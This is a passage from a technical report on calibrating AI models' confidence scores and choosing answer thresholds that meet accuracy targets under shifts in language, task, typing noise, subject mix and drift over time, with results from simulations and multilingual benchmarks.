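Ordinary recalibration fits the whole confidence scale, so the many cases far from the threshold can dominate the fit. Mishra and colleagues propose two versions that prioritise calibration near the threshold, because calibration there maximises net benefit if the score ranks cases correctly. Both fit the same two-parameter curve as Platt scaling.

The first version gives each labelled case a weight of

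exp(−(o − t)²/λ),

where o is the observed accuracy of cases with similar confidence, t is the threshold and λ controls how fast the weights fall. With a threshold of 0.9 and λ of 0.01, the assistant's answers above 0.95, which are 98% accurate, get a weight of 0.53. Those in the band, at 80%, get 0.37, and those below 0.85, at 60%, get almost none. The average weight is 0.46, so the 1,000 labels count as only about 460 and the fitted curve is less stable.

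The second version gives every case full weight but restricts the choice of curve. It estimates the highest net benefit that any recalibration could reach, then picks the best-fitting curve among those whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum.

Mishra and colleagues tested both on simulated patients, using a treatment threshold of 0.3. In one simulation, the original score underestimated risk near the threshold and overestimated it elsewhere. Its net benefit was 0.430 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

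| Labelled patients | Ordinary recalibration | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.458 |
| 1,000 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.481 |
| 5,000 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| 10,000 | 0.457 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

With 500 or 1,000 patients, the weighted version had too little data near the threshold and gave the same result as ordinary recalibration. The procedure is designed to do this. It chooses λ by cross-validation and makes the weights nearly equal when the data can't support unequal ones. In another simulation, the score overestimated risk everywhere. Ordinary recalibration with 500 patients raised net benefit from 0.282 to 0.417, and the special versions added no further benefit.

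For the 538 Black men in the cardiovascular study, the estimated net benefit was 0.165 after ordinary recalibration, 0.211 with the constraint and 0.295 with weights. The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.013 to 0.577, so the improvement is only suggestive.

Both versions can make calibration worse away from the threshold. This does no harm while the threshold stays fixed, but the recalibrated values may be wrong for any other use. An operator who also needs a higher threshold for large refunds would have to recalibrate separately for that threshold.

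### Changes in language, task and typing

Brom calls the gap between the true accuracy of the accepted answers and the target the "slack". A threshold still meets the target on new data if accuracy among the accepted answers falls by no more than the slack. Choosing the lowest certified threshold removes most of the slack. On the assistant's labelled answers, the slack for a 95% target is 2.6 points at a threshold of 0.9 but only 1.4 points at 0.75.

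MASSIVE contains the same requests in 52 locales (languages or regional versions of them), so it can be used to test whether a threshold set in one locale holds in others. With a threshold set in American English for a 95% target, Jev answered more than 99% of the English requests, and 96.2% of its answers were right, 1.2 points above the target. The same threshold met the target in 8 of the other 51 locales, all of them locales where Jev's accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less. In the remaining 43, accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more. Expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.03 in every locale, so a low ECE did not mean that the threshold would hold.

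Collecting 1,000 labels in each language helped, but not everywhere. When Learn then Test set a new threshold for each locale, Laya as released met the target in 35 of the 51 locales, compared with 3 when each locale used its lowest passing threshold. With the Learn then Test thresholds, Laya answered a median of only 45 requests per 1,000. The fine-tuned version answered a median of 752 but met the target in 20 locales. Brom judged each locale on a single set of 1,000 test items, so some of these failures may be due to chance.

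Shen set thresholds on science questions for an error limit of 20%, then applied them to questions about misconceptions. The error rate exceeded the limit for all five models tested, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature on 200 labelled questions from the second task reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but its coverage fell from 99% to 35%. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose confidence is a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be correct, the excess stayed at about 30 points.

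Ordinary typing mistakes can have the same effect as a new language. Brom added typos to 10% of the words, swapped some neighbouring words and removed accents, capitals and punctuation. The fine-tuned Laya's accuracy on Portuguese requests fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and thresholds set on clean text missed a 95% target every time. Jev's accuracy on English requests fell by only 1.3 points, but its thresholds missed the target in 75% of samples.

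Brom recovered about half of the lost accuracy without new labels by adding noise to half of Laya's training examples. Accuracy on noisy Portuguese text rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, and accuracy on clean text did not fall. The threshold still has to come from labelled cases that contain as many mistakes as real messages do.

### Errors hidden within subjects

A threshold can also fail when the overall mix of questions stays the same but each user asks about only one subject, because errors no longer cancel across subjects as they did in the *Chinese Decision* results. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) demonstrated this in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, using models that are now old. One model's ECE was only 0.02 on a mix of five subjects, but it was higher on each subject alone. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Jev as a detector. Its ECE was 0.047 across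 all benchmarks combined, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168, more than twice what chance would produce in samples of that size.

Li and colleagues trained a second language model to correct this. It reads 20 unlabelled questions from a new mix of subjects and predicts the accuracy above each threshold. For Google's PaLM 2 on the MMLU exam questions, thresholds chosen this way reached a 90% accuracy target in 85% of the mixes, compared with 64% for thresholds based on all subjects together. However, PaLM 2 answered 80% of the questions it would have got right, down from 88%.

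The method needs no labels for a new mix, but training the second model requires a large labelled collection already sorted by subject. The method also offers no guarantee, and thresholds still missed the target in 15% of the mixes.

### Drift over time

Brom also simulated changes during use, in streams of 9,000 requests. New kinds of request appeared partway through one stream, and two pairs of intents swapped meanings in another. Labels came from reviewers' answers to deferred cases and from a random audit of 5% of the accepted ones. The table shows the share of 500-request windows after the change with accuracy below 95%, and the average cost per request, counting each error as ten reviews.

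| What the operator updates | Below target, new requests | Below target, swapped meanings | Cost, new requests | Cost, swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| The model, every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| The estimated accuracy of each confidence band | 57% | 38% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The same, giving old labels less weight | 26% | 22% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
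| The threshold, by Learn then Test in every window | 37% | 21% | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Updating the threshold or the accuracy estimates worked better than retraining the model, but no method met the target in more than about four fifths of the windows. The repairs also needed many labels. Learn then Test used 302 per 1,000 requests in the first stream and 572 in the second. A procedure that retrained the model only after strong evidence of a problem used just 110 and 133, but 86% and 93% of the windows fell below the target.

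Learn then Test did much better when typing noise rose and fell gradually in a regular cycle. When it set a new threshold in every window, accuracy was below the target in about 1% of windows, and it used 334 labels per 1,000 requests. When the requests switched from Portuguese to English, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and leaving everything alone did only slightly worse than the best repair.

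An operator who only needs to keep the number of reviews steady has a much easier task, because counting abstentions takes no labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds for a target abstention rate on one half of a test set, and the rate on the other half differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. The two halves came from the same data, so this doesn't show that such a threshold still gives the target rate after the data drifts. But the operator can keep counting abstentions and reset the threshold as often as necessary. This keeps the number of reviews steady even if accuracy is falling, so the operator still needs labelled answers to detect a fall in accuracy.
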